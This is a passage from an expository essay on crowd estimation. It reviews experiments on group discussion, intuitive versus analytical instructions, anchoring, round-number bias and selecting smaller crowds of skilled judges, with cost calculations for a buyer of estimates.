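If the variance falls and the error of the mean stays the same, the average individual must have improved. Farrell found this improvement in the same data and suggested that the higher confidence came with better answers and higher rewards. The Lorenz team's *Reply to Farrell* (2011) points out that students stated their confidence before they learned what they had earned. Seeing others' estimates can thus make individuals more accurate without helping a buyer who averages the estimates.

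With 24 group answers per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. There was a slight improvement among students who saw the group mean, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to the skew. On all six questions, the arithmetic mean of first answers was too high and the geometric mean was too low. For murders, the true number was 198, the arithmetic mean 838 and the geometric mean 174. Showing students the arithmetic mean drew their answers upwards, which happened to be towards the truth. Questions that people tend to overestimate would have given the opposite result.

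### One minute of discussion in Buenos Aires

The best evidence that contact between people can help comes from an experiment that let them talk. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom*, ran it from the stage of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires with an audience of 5,180. Everyone first wrote down private answers to eight general knowledge questions, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, while a sixth person recorded the results without taking part. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again in private.

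The private answers show why a large crowd may not be enough. Stafford's newsletter post *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* gives two of the audience's averages: 344.4 metres for the height of the Eiffel Tower, which is 6 per cent too high, and 19.5 for the number of Roman emperors, when there were 134. Stafford suggests that people counted the famous emperors they could remember.

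Navajas and colleagues analysed the 280 groups with complete answer sheets, 1,400 people in all. They compared the mean of several groups' agreed answers with the mean of individuals' private first answers.

| Agreed answers averaged | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | private answers of the same 5 or 10 people | no better |
| 3 | private answers of the same 15 people | better |
| 4 | private answers of the same 20 people | better |
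| 4 | private answers of all 1,400 people | error 49.2% lower |

The average of 1,400 private answers contains very little noise, so its remaining error was almost all shared. The average of four agreed answers still contains noise, which can only add to its average distance from the truth. If the reported errors are distances, discussion must have removed at least half of the shared error, which no number of extra private answers could have done.

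A second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement. On the four questions that groups had not discussed, the error of the averaged private answers fell by less than 3 per cent between the first answers and the second. On the discussed questions, individual error fell by 31 per cent, and averages of the revised private answers were more accurate overall than averages of the answers the groups had agreed on.

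Discussion also brought the answers within each group closer together, as in Zurich, but moved the groups further apart. People in the same group therefore shared much of their error afterwards, while different groups' errors could still cancel. Taking each revised answer from a different group reduced the error by a further 26 per cent compared with taking the same number of answers from whole groups.

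The researchers then tried to reproduce the agreed answers by applying seven rules to the members' first answers. These rules included taking the mean, the median, a mean weighted by confidence and the answer of the most confident member. The agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. In a repeat of the experiment, 100 students rated from 0 to 10 how far various procedures had contributed to their agreement. Sharing arguments and reasoning together received a mean rating of 7.7, while averaging the estimates received between 3.5 and 5.0. Four agreed answers from these students were also more accurate than the mean of all 5,180 private answers in the auditorium.

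Groups discussed only four questions, and the students discussed the same four, so the very small p-values are evidence for the result on those questions only. The comparison also used the plain mean of the private answers, which a long tail can distort. Navajas and colleagues discarded only answers more than 15 times as far from the median as a typical answer. The median of all the private answers might have been harder to beat.

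### Conversations in chatrooms

Part of the same team has since repeated the experiment online and recorded what people said (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026, *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*). They put 500 people in Argentina into groups of four. Each group had up to five minutes in a text chatroom to agree on an answer to each of four questions, drawn at random from a list of eight. The agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on the researchers' scale, 39 per cent lower than the 1.18 for the mean of the same four people's private answers.

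The study discarded answers more than 2.5 times as far from the median as a typical one, so a long tail is a less likely explanation here than in the auditorium. It compares equal numbers of people, for example eight agreed answers against 32 private ones. This supports the claim that discussion beats averaging the same people's private answers, but it is a weaker result than four groups beating 1,400 individuals. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), which tries the method on language models, cites three other replications with people, from 2021, 2022 and 2024.

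Ten raters read the chatroom conversations and judged how much each group had pooled its members' numbers and how much it had broken the question into parts, a method often called Fermi estimation. For example, a group might treat the Eiffel Tower as a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high, and arrive at 350 metres without using anyone's first guess. Groups that reasoned more in this way tended to make smaller errors, though the correlation was only −0.20. These groups had not started with better private answers.

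This suggests how discussion can reduce a shared bias. Suppose everyone in a group first guesses that there were about 20 Roman emperors. One member then recalls that Rome had emperors for some 500 years, and another guesses that each reigned for about five years. Dividing 500 by five gives 100, which is far closer to the correct answer of 134 than any average of the first guesses.

To test whether breaking questions down causes the improvement, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told 30 groups to do so and another 30 to share their numbers and combine them. The agreed answers beat 73 per cent of the members' first answers in groups told to break the questions down and 63 per cent in groups told to share numbers. The difference in error was barely significant (p = 0.039), and the confidence interval for its size included zero. In a third experiment, 80 people broke questions down in groups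 of four and 80 did so alone. Both improved, but those in groups gave more accurate final answers. People in groups also remarked that a figure was too high or too low more often in conversation than people working alone did in their notes, so part of the advantage may come from catching one another's mistakes.

### Why contact helps in some experiments and harms in others

The Zurich students and the chatroom groups both worked in small, separate groups, so separation alone doesn't produce the gain. The Zurich students saw only one another's numbers, while the chatroom groups could exchange arguments. Someone who sees a number without the reasoning behind it can move towards it or ignore it, but can't correct it. An argument can bring in a fact that the others had forgotten, and that can reduce an error everybody shares.

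Keeping groups separate still matters, because even a good discussion can settle on a wrong answer. With many small groups, each such failure affects only one of several agreed answers. Simoiu's running median connected all the workers on a question in a single chain, so an early mistake affected everyone after it.

The effect of seeing others' answers also depends on how the first answers are distributed. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants, including the one in Zurich. For each question, they measured whether a log-normal curve fitted the first answers better than a bell curve did. Compared with groups that didn't exchange information, groups that did ended up with more accurate averages when the log-normal curve fitted better, and less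 accurate averages when the bell curve did.

Their explanation is that contact gives some members more influence than others. In their model, a randomly chosen person's first answer gets an extra weight of ω, so the group's average becomes

ω × (that person's answer) + (1 − ω) × (mean of all first answers).

Giving one random person extra weight only adds noise when the answers are bell-shaped. When they have a long upper tail, the mean is often far too high, and a random person probably answered below it. Suppose the crowd is very large, the median answer is correct, and the natural logarithms of the answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is then 65 per cent too high, and giving one random person a third of the weight brings the group's average closer to the truth 69 times in 100.

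This benefit depends on how error is measured. In the same example, the mean squared error more than doubles, because the random person occasionally gives an enormous answer. Almaatouq and colleagues measured how often the average came closer, and note that other measures can give different results. The median or the geometric mean of private answers would be exactly right in this example, and neither requires anyone to talk.

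That helps to reconcile the experiments with Simoiu's. Taking the median already removes most of the error that comes from a long tail, so showing people others' numbers can correct less error, and it can still spread early mistakes. Discussion can improve even on a median if it reduces a bias that most people share.

### What an agreed answer costs

Discussion takes up every participant's time at once. The discussion costs in the table are based on Simoiu's rate of $9 an hour. They exclude the cost of collecting private answers beforehand and of the person who kept the record in Buenos Aires.

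| | Auditorium, groups of five | Chatroom, groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Time per private answer | 20 seconds | about 38 seconds |
| Working time per agreed answer | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Price of an agreed answer | $0.75 | $3.00 |
| Private answers for the same money | 15 | 32 |

The chatroom figure is high partly because groups that agreed early had to wait for the five minutes to end. Chatroom participants actually received lottery tickets worth about $6 an hour on average. At that rate, an agreed answer cost $2. Simoiu's workers took ten seconds per answer, so $3 would have bought 120 of their answers.

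Whether discussion is worth paying for depends on how many private answers the buyer already has. With only a few, more private answers are usually the better purchase, since one or two agreed answers in Buenos Aires did no better than the same people answering alone. For someone who already has 100 answers to one of Simoiu's questions, another $12 would buy either 480 more private answers, which would reduce the typical error by about 2.5 per cent, or four agreed answers from chatrooms. Discussion reduced error by much more than that in both Argentine experiments, but they used a dozen questions at most, and nobody has tried discussion on close to as many questions as Simoiu's thousand.

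Groups are also harder to organise than individuals. Crowd workers normally answer whenever they like, while a discussion needs four or five of them online together until the end. Even in an auditorium, only 280 of a possible 946 groups handed in complete papers.

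## Changing how people are asked: intuitive and analytical guesses, and round numbers

Discussion reduced an error that a whole audience in Buenos Aires shared, but it needs several people together at the same time. A buyer can instead change the question and let everyone answer alone. If two versions of a question lead people into different mistakes, averaging the answers to both will leave less shared error than averaging the answers to either one.

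Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, tested this by instructing people how to think. Psychologists often distinguish intuition, which is quick and relies on an overall impression, from analysis, which is slow and weighs separate facts. Keck and Tang expected the two to draw on partly different information and so produce less similar errors.

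At a European university, 152 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events. The 51 in the intuitive group had seven seconds per question and were told not to think consciously about the right answer. The 48 in the analytical group had unlimited time and were told to consider their reasons carefully and ignore first impressions. The 53 in the control group had unlimited time and no instructions about how to decide. Everyone received €6 and could win another €6 for accuracy.

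Keck and Tang then drew random crowds, either entirely from a single group or half from the analytical group and half from the intuitive one. They took the mean of each crowd's answers to each question and repeated this 10,000 times for every crowd size. The table gives the average distance from the true date, in years.

| People averaged | Analytical | Intuitive | Control | Half analytical, half intuitive |
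|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 203 | 186 | 197 |
| 2 | 150 | 159 | 144 | 141 |
| 5 | 116 | 118 | 110 | 99 |
| 10 | 101 | 99 | 94 | 77 |
| 20 | 92 | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| 48 | 88 | 82 | 79 | 52 |

Single respondents were about equally inaccurate under all three sets of instructions, yet mixed crowds of ten people from the two instructed groups did slightly better than 48 people from the control group. The researchers conclude that going beyond 20 people had only a very small effect. This is true of the control group, where adding 28 people lowered the error by 7 per cent, but in the mixed crowds the same increase lowered it by 17 per cent.

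The advantage of mixed crowds over purely analytical ones also grew with crowd size. It was 8 years for two people, which could be chance, and 35 years for 48 people (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 56). Mixing reduces only the error people share, which matters little in a pair.

### What one mixed crowd replaces

To measure error correlation, Keck and Tang correlated the signed errors of two randomly chosen people across the 40 questions and averaged the result over 10,000 pairs. The average correlation was 0.18 between two analytical respondents, 0.07 between two intuitive ones, 0.16 between two from the control group, and −0.03 between an analytical and an intuitive respondent.

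In a large mixed crowd, about half the pairs contain one analytical and one intuitive person, a quarter contain two analytical people, and a quarter contain two intuitive people. The average correlation therefore approaches 0.0475, and the effective crowd size can rise to about 21, compared with a cap of about 6 for the control group. If everybody's errors are equally large, four people from a mixed crowd are worth 8 from the control group, six are worth 26, and eight are worth more than any number of control respondents.

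These figures rest on small correlations, so they are worth checking against the errors in the table. The effective size predicts the ratio of a crowd's error to one person's.

| Crowd of 48 | Average correlation | Effective size | Predicted share of one person's error | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 0.18 | 5.1 | 44% | 46% |
| Intuitive | 0.07 | 11.2 | 30% | 40% |
| Control | 0.16 | 5.6 | 42% | 42% |
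| Half and half | 0.05 | 15.2 | 26% | 27% |

The prediction fails only for the intuitive crowd. This may be because people answering by intuition dated most events too late, or most too early, and a correlation doesn't measure that kind of bias.

In the control group, further opinions quickly lose value. By the same formula, the second member adds the equivalent of 0.72 of an independent person, the tenth adds 0.15 and the twentieth 0.05. Clemen and Winkler studied this decline as a problem of buying information. They found that with positive dependence, the value of each further source can fall very rapidly, and that even an unlimited number of sources can be worth considerably less than knowing the truth. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explain the result geometrically and describe the contribution of one more correlated expert as "usually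 very little". In the mixed crowd, the nineteenth and twentieth members still add about 0.28 each, five times as much as the twentieth control respondent.

In Broomell and Budescu's model of why opinions correlate, each judge combines the same pieces of evidence, with personal weights and some random error. Two judges agree more when they weight the evidence alike and when the pieces of evidence agree. Instructions could change the weights, but that would do little to reduce agreement when all the evidence supports the same answer. Recruiting different kinds of people may not change the weights much. University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) reports that demographically diverse crowds were hardly more accurate than uniform ones, which weakens the earlier case for recruiting widely.

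### Football matches and photographs

Keck and Tang repeated the experiment with 98 people who gave probabilities of a win, draw or loss for the 48 group matches of the 2018 football World Cup. They measured errors against the probabilities implied by betting odds. Errors in the control group correlated at 0.90, so averaging an unlimited number of such people would be about as accurate as averaging 1.1 people with independent errors. Between the two instructed groups, errors correlated at 0.41. Averaging the estimates of one person from each instructed group gave a mean error of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.7 for the average of 31 control respondents.

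Measured against the actual match results, however, the largest crowds of both kinds did worse than a forecast giving each of the three possible outcomes a probability of one third in every match. On a squared-error score summed over the outcomes, where lower is better, the largest mixed crowds scored 0.69 and the largest control crowds 0.78, while the equal-probability forecast would have scored 0.67.

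In the third study, 3,695 Mechanical Turk workers each estimated the weight of one person from a photograph. Each of the 40 photographs received about 31 estimates under each set of instructions. The average of 30 estimates was off by 27.2 lb when all the workers were analytical, 33.5 lb when all were intuitive, and 19.8 lb when half were analytical and half intuitive. Mixing in the less accurate intuitive workers thus reduced the crowd's error, and even a mixed pair, off by 24.8 lb, was more accurate than the 30 analytical workers.

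Such a gain is possible when the two groups' shared errors are unrelated. An equal mixture then beats the better group as long as the other group's shared error is less than about 1.7 times as large. But it is surprising that the errors were unrelated here, because somebody who looks heavier in a photograph than in life should mislead people whether or not they stop to think. The mixed crowd would have been off by about 30 lb if both groups had missed in the same direction on every photograph, and by about 22 lb if their misses had been unrelated and followed a bell curve. The reported figure is slightly lower than both. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much beforehand, and the study did not record how anybody reached an answer.

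An independent replication would therefore be valuable, but nobody seems to have published one. Later work leaves the explanation open. *Intuitive and deliberate decisions* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) reports an experiment with 128 people and finds that one model of thinking can account for both kinds of decision. Mixing the two could still help, since one process can give different answers when it starts from different information. *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate* analyses 21,739 judgments of people's characteristics from short videos. Intuitive and deliberate judgments were equally accurate, much as they were for single respondents who dated historical events, but the published summary does not cover averages of the two.

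### Pushing two halves of a crowd in opposite directions

A more direct way to give people different errors is to mislead them on purpose. Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas (2023), in *Extremizing Judgements Produces More Inaccurate Individuals but Wiser Crowds*, asked half of a crowd whether a quantity was above or below a very low number, and asked the other half the same about a very high number. Everyone then estimated the quantity. People's estimates shift towards such a number, called an anchor, even when they know it isn't the answer.

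The pulls of the low and high anchors need not cancel. In the researchers' model, an anchor has more influence the closer it is to the truth. In one of their simulations, the true value is 324 and the crowd would average 250 without an anchor. When half the crowd gets an anchor of 10 and the other half gets 1,000, the halves average about 109 and 488. The whole crowd then averages about 298, which reduces the shared error from 74 to 26. But replacing the 1,000 with 2,000 gives an average of about 230, which is worse than using no anchors.

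In experiments with 120 Mechanical Turk workers, 396 people in Argentina and 620 online participants in the United States, the anchored crowds had lower error at every size tested. Participants in Argentina estimated percentages, and the anchors were 5 and 95 for all 30 questions, so choosing them didn't require knowing the answers. Without anchors, people guessed too high when the truth was below 50 and too low when it was above. The half of the crowd whose anchor was on the same side of 50 as the truth came close to it, which moved the overall average in the right direction. The very small p-values come from comparing resampled crowds, a problem that also affected the study recommending 10 or 11 workers.

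The published version, *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds*, reports four experiments with 1,362 people. *The nature of anchor-biased estimates* (2024), by a second team, reports similar results and includes physicians' forecasts of COVID-19 infections. Its simulations showed that the method helps most when a crowd is biased and may not help one that is already fairly accurate. For second guesses from the same person, *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* similarly reports a benefit from imagining somebody who disagrees, but only on difficult questions.

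Anchoring makes individual answers worse and spreads them further apart. A buyer who calculated crowd size from that spread would hire too many people, because the gap between the two halves of the crowd adds no noise to the average as long as the halves are the same size. Copying in Zurich would have led the buyer to hire too few.

### Typing a number or clicking a line

People who type an estimate tend to choose a round number. Shape of Code's *Estimating quantities from several hundred to several thousand* (2022) found round numbers in 46 per cent of estimates from an experiment in which 196 people guessed how many dots were in an image.

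Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, tested whether another response format would prevent this. They divided 1,805 people in Japan among seven formats. One group typed a number, and the other six marked a position on a line. The line formats differed in their labels and in whether people clicked or dragged. About half the participants estimated the number of dots in nine pictures, each shown for five seconds, on a range from 0 to 1,000. The rest answered 11 general knowledge questions, such as the height of Mont Blanc on a range from 0 to 10,000 metres.

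For the dot pictures, an answer counted as round if it was a multiple of 100. People who typed their answers gave round ones for 5.5 of the nine pictures on average, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 for those who used a line. On the 11 knowledge questions, people who typed gave 6.5 round answers on average, and those who used a line gave 1.1 to 1.4. The design of the line made little difference.

Honda and colleagues then simulated crowds of 2 to 50 people and fitted a curve to their accuracy:

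share of error removed = a × bn/(1 + bn).

Here the error removed is measured against the error of single answers in the worst format. The parameter a is the share of that error an unlimited crowd would remove, so it determines how much error would remain. The parameter b describes how quickly the share removed approaches a as the crowd grows. Reaching 90 per cent of the possible improvement takes 9/b people, so halving b doubles the number of people needed.

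Typing had the lowest b on all nine dot questions and on eight of the 11 knowledge questions, so small crowds gained less from averaging typed answers. Typing had no such disadvantage in the floor. It had the highest a on nine of the 20 questions and the lowest on four, although chance alone would put any one of the seven formats first on about three. For one picture, typed answers were among the worst in crowds of two and the best in crowds of more than 20.

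Rounding is probably too small an error to explain the slower convergence, which the researchers attribute to round numbers. Rounding to the nearest 100 shifts an answer by 25 on average, or 2.5 per cent of the range. Marking a line is no more precise. Angelike and Reips (2026, *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*) asked 222 people to mark percentages such as 25 or 80 on an unmarked line. Those who clicked were off by 2.7 percentage points on average, and those who dragged a slider by 3.7. People using a phone were off by 4.8, and those using a computer by 3.3.

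If people's dot estimates have a standard deviation of 150, rounding them all to the nearest 100 increases the variance, and so the number of people needed for the same precision, by less than 4 per cent. The wider spread of typed answers has a larger effect. Typed answers had the widest spread of the seven formats on 18 of the 20 questions, and a spread 10 per cent wider requires 21 per cent more people. The difference may arise because people answering on a line avoid its ends, which would narrow the spread but also pull the average towards the middle. This could explain why the lines helped small crowds without lowering the floor.

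When people mostly agree, rounding can increase the error that remains however many answers are averaged. Suppose their private opinions average 180 with a standard deviation of 20, and everybody rounds to the nearest 100. About 93 per cent will answer 200 and the rest 100, so even an unlimited crowd will average 193. When the standard deviation is 50 or more, the roundings up and down cancel almost completely. A buyer can ignore rounding when answers are widely scattered, but should ask for an exact figure, or have people mark their answer on a line, when nearly everybody gives the same answer.

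### Better questions or more people

At the 2.5 cents per answer from the thousand-question study, if a line narrowed the spread enough that a buyer needed a sixth fewer workers, it would save only about 13 cents on a question with 30 answers. On 1,000 questions it would save about $130, which is probably worth the few minutes it takes to change the form. But the buyer must know a sensible range before drawing a line, and we can't tell from the experiment how much the range itself helps, because the people who typed their answers were also told it.

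Instructions that reduce shared error are worth more. On the historical dates, using 48 control respondents instead of ten mixed respondents would raise the price from 25 cents to $1.20 without improving the estimate. The instructions cost almost nothing to write, and a seven-second limit may make half the answers cheaper.

The evidence for such a large saving is still narrow. It comes mostly from general knowledge, dots, photographs and short-term forecasts, and the confidence intervals around the benefit of mixing are wide. Keck and Tang expect mixing to fail where intuition is much less accurate than analysis, as in problems that need formal logic. Before paying for a long list, a buyer could test whether mixing helps on their own kind of question by putting 20 questions with known answers to 40 workers, 10 with each set of instructions and 20 with none. That takes 800 answers and costs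 about $20 at the same rate.

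## Fantasy football and the case for fewer, better judges

A buyer can use questions with known answers to learn which instructions work and which workers are accurate, and could then average only the best workers' estimates. Several studies have found that a group picked this way beats the whole crowd, mostly with people who had a track record on the same kind of question.

### Choosing a captain

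The largest of these studies, *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014), used the Fantasy Premier League, an online game in which each participant, called a manager, picks 15 footballers from the English Premier League and earns points for what they do in real matches. Every week the manager names one of them captain, which doubles that footballer's points. The study treated the choice of captain as a vote for the footballer who would score the most points that week.

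Goldstein and colleagues collected the weekly choices of 100,000 randomly chosen managers in the 2012/13 season and excluded the 38,365 who were new to the game. They ranked the other 61,635 by a predicted score based only on how many earlier seasons each had played and how well they had finished, so anyone could have made the ranking before the first match. For each group size, they took the top managers on the list, found their most popular captain each week and added up the points those captains scored over the 38 weeks.

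| Whose choice of captain | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| One manager at random | 212 |
| One at random from the top 10,000 | 245 |
| One at random from the top 100 | 277 |
| One at random from the top 10 | 302 |
| Most popular choice of all 61,635 | about 280 |
| Most popular choice of the top managers, for any group up to 10,000 | more than 300 |

The gain over the whole crowd was therefore at least 20 points, or 7 per cent. No single group size was clearly best. Totals fluctuated as each manager joined a small group, and fell steadily only in larger groups. A "smaller" crowd here could still contain a sixth of all the managers. With their own choices, 93 per cent of the top 10,000 managers scored below 300 points.

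One season is weak evidence for a gain of this size. A striker earns 2 points for playing most of a match and 10 if he also scores twice, so three weeks in which the top managers chose the right striker would be enough to explain the gain. The groups also overlapped and all voted on the same 38 weeks, so their agreement adds little evidence.

### Why votes can favour smaller groups

Goldstein and colleagues explain the result with a model in which managers choose between two footballers by majority vote. Adding a manager helps if that manager's edge over a coin toss is at least about half the group's average edge. If members are right 70 per cent of the time on average, a new member must be right at least 60 per cent of the time to improve the group. In one example, the best manager is right 80 per cent of the time and each further manager's edge is 2 per cent smaller than the previous manager's.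 The majority is then most accurate with 61 managers, and a large enough crowd does worse than the best manager alone.

In the work mentioned earlier, Mirta Galesic and colleagues found that five to seven voters have an advantage over a larger group. The Santa Fe Institute explains that this happens when most questions are easy and a few are hard. It doesn't depend on picking better people. Suppose each expert is right 80 per cent of the time on easy questions and 40 per cent of the time on hard ones, and three questions in four are easy. A single expert is right 70 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven is right 80 per cent of the time. A very large group gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. The smaller group does better because, on a hard question, it sometimes happens to include enough people who are right to form a majority.

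A group's vote is either right or wrong regardless of the margin, so a group that would otherwise be wrong can gain from noise, which may tip the vote to the right answer. Noise has no such benefit when numbers are averaged, so the result is no reason to ask seven people for a number instead of 70.

### One judge, a few, or everybody

The case for averaging fewer people's estimates depends on choosing those people well. In the second half of 2005, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel. In the next half-year, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation. Mannes, Soll and Larrick use this example in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, a draft of a paper they published in 2014, to introduce the compromise of ranking judges on past results and averaging the top few.

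They tested it on 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and on about 28,000 economists' forecasts of six American indicators. The table gives the error of each method as a share of the average judge's error. The small crowds had two to ten people, and the figures are averages over those sizes.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
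|---|---|---|
| Best judge on the last question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge on the whole record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Small crowd, ranked on the last question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Small crowd, ranked on the whole record | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Everybody | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The small crowds were much more accurate than the best single judge, but only slightly more accurate, if at all, than the whole crowd. In the laboratory, no small crowd chosen on a single past answer beat the average of everybody. A group of seven chosen on their whole record had an error of 0.56, 11 per cent less than the whole crowd, though even that difference was barely significant. Among the economists, three people chosen on their last result had an error of 0.75, about 5 per cent less than the full panel.

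The published paper added simulations and extended the analysis to 90 data sets. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, a talk on the same research, Soll (2013) recommends averaging the estimates of the five judges with the best recent results. In these data, five did well in a wide range of conditions, while both the whole crowd and the single best judge did badly in some. Five is a convenient number more than an exact optimum. Olsson and Loveday (2015) report in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* that the best size in the published results was roughly 5 to 13.

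The best method depends on how much the judges differ in skill and how well their past results reveal it. If the judges are about equally good, ranking them mostly reflects luck, and dropping people throws away useful estimates. A single judge is the best choice only when one person is far better than the rest and the buyer can tell who it is. Averaging a few good judges works best when past results can separate the better half of a panel from the worse half but can't identify the best person.

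Mannes and colleagues also gave 80 students the past results of 11 economists and had them choose, over 24 rounds, whose forecasts of an interest rate to use. Students who could pick either one economist or the average of all 11 picked one economist 80 per cent of the time. When students could average any number, they most often chose two. Always averaging the full panel would have given an error of 0.48, compared with 0.51 for the previous round's best two, 0.47 for its best three and 0.46 for its best six. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than the full panel. Always using the best group size would have improved only slightly on the full panel, and students lost more by relying on too few economists.

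Olsson and Loveday report larger gains from American and European economic forecasts. Choosing economists on their results in the previous quarter reduced the mean squared error by 16 per cent compared with the whole panel, though choosing them on all past results brought no gain. The best method started with the whole panel, repeatedly removed the economist whose removal most improved the group's past accuracy, and ended with about ten people. It reduced the mean squared error by 26 per cent, making the typical error about 14 per cent smaller. A forecaster would probably gain less in practice, because many of the forecasts were for the current or next calendar year, so the true figures the method used to score last quarter's forecasts would often not yet have existed.

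### Less bias, more noise

The trade-off is simple to write down. Let B be the shared bias of the whole crowd of N people and V the average variance of their individual deviations. Let B′ and V′ be the same quantities for the k people the buyer keeps. If individual deviations are independent, the smaller group has the lower mean squared error when

B² − B′² > V′/k − V/N.

The left side is the squared bias that the buyer removes by dropping the weaker judges, and the right side is the noise the buyer adds by averaging fewer people.

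If the better judges have the same shared bias as everyone else, the left side is zero and the condition becomes V′/V < k/N. Keeping a fifth of the crowd then helps only if those people have less than a fifth of the crowd's average variance. This is hard to achieve, so most of the benefit of selection has to come from choosing judges with less shared bias.

For example, suppose a crowd has 20 skilled workers, whose estimates have a spread of 15, and 80 weaker workers, whose estimates have a spread of 30. The skilled workers share a bias of 5. In one version of the example, the weaker workers have the same bias, and in the other, they have a bias of 15 in the same direction. The table gives the root mean squared error.

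| Workers averaged | Weaker workers' bias is 5 | Weaker workers' bias is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 skilled | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 5 skilled | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 20 skilled | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 5.7 | 13.3 |

When all 100 workers have the same bias, the 80 weaker ones are worth keeping, even though each is twice as noisy as a skilled worker. When the weaker workers have a larger bias, the average of just two skilled workers has a lower error than the average of all 100. If the weaker workers' bias were −5, it would partly cancel the skilled workers' bias, and the whole crowd's error would be only 4.1.

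A buyer who tests workers one at a time and stops at the first who makes the average noisier can miss that the whole crowd would do better. If k unbiased people have an average variance of V′, one more person lowers the noise in their mean only if that person's variance is below (2 + 1/k)V′, or about twice the average. A weaker worker has four times a skilled worker's variance, so adding one to the skilled group raises the noise. Adding ten to the 20 skilled workers raises the noise variance from 11.25 to 15. The variance then falls as more weaker workers join, returning to 11.25 with 40 of them and reaching 7.65 with all 80.

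The same example shows why following one judge is risky. Under Davis-Stober and colleagues' definition from the first section, a wise crowd has to beat a single member chosen at random, but the better members can be more likely choices. Suppose the skilled workers have a spread of only 10 and the weaker ones have the larger bias. A skilled worker's typical error is then 11.2, a weaker worker's is 33.5, and the whole crowd's is about 13.3. A buyer who follows one person has to pick a skilled one at least 95 times in 100 to beat the crowd's expected squared error. Picking a weaker worker does less harm when the buyer averages five people. Even if the skilled workers have their original spread of 15, the average of four skilled workers and one weaker one has a typical error of 11.0. With three skilled and two weaker workers it is 13.4, about the same as for the whole crowd.

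Goldstein and colleagues suggest another reason to drop weaker judges. Better-informed people may already have taken the others' information into account, and people competing for a prize may give that information too much weight. Including the weaker judges in the average would then exaggerate it further. This could apply to economists who read one another's forecasts, but not to crowd workers who answer alone, since they don't have one another's information.

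### What a track record costs

All of this requires a track record, which a buyer with a single unusual question for anonymous workers doesn't have. Even a track record may be a poor guide to the next task. In Carvalho and colleagues' study, some workers ranked poorly overall but did best on one text, although with only three texts this could easily be chance. Skill also persists much more in some subjects than in others, as Simoiu and colleagues' results for country populations and retail prices showed.

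For forecasting tournaments, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2 per cent. With 2,000 people and 100 questions, organisers would collect 200,000 answers to find 40 forecasters. At the 2.5 cents per answer that Simoiu's workers earned, this would cost $5,000, not including answers to the buyer's own questions.

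A less ambitious screening can work when workers differ as much as those in the example. Suppose the weaker workers have a bias of 15, errors follow a bell curve, and the buyer ranks all 100 workers by their squared errors on questions with known answers. Choosing 20 workers at random would yield about four skilled ones. Choosing the top 20 on one known question yields about seven, and their average is barely more accurate than the whole crowd's. Using five questions yields about 14 and reduces the typical error from 13.3 to 9.2. The 500 answers needed for this screening cost $12.50. Asking only the chosen 20 saves $2 on each later question, so the screening pays for itself by the seventh.

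But picking workers may not be the best use of those answers. If the bias is the same on every question, subtracting the whole crowd's average error on the five known questions leaves a typical error of only 3.0. Picking workers works better when the shared error changes direction from question to question. A correction can't remove that kind of error, but more accurate workers have less of it.

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many known questions, or controls, to mix in with the real ones. In their simplest model, each worker has a personal bias that stays the same on every question, plus fresh noise with variance σ². The buyer estimates a worker's bias from k controls, subtracts it from the worker's other answers and averages the results. With r workers answering each real question, the mean squared error is

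(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k).

The 1/k term arises because the biases are not known exactly. If each worker answers ℓ questions, only ℓ − k are real questions, so more controls also mean a smaller r. The best number of controls is about √ℓ. An extra control uses about 1/ℓ of the worker's answers and reduces the 1/k term by about 1/k², and these two effects balance when k² is about ℓ.

| Questions per worker | Best number of controls | Real questions | Equivalent real questions if biases were known |
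|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 25 | 4 | 21 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 9 | 91 | 81.9 |
| 400 | 19 | 381 | 362.0 |

Controls therefore take up almost half the value of a list of ten answers but less than a tenth of the value of a list of 400. The number of controls should be larger if workers differ in how noisy they are, because the buyer has more to estimate. It should be about √(2ℓ) if they differ only in noise and about √(3ℓ) if they differ in both noise and bias.

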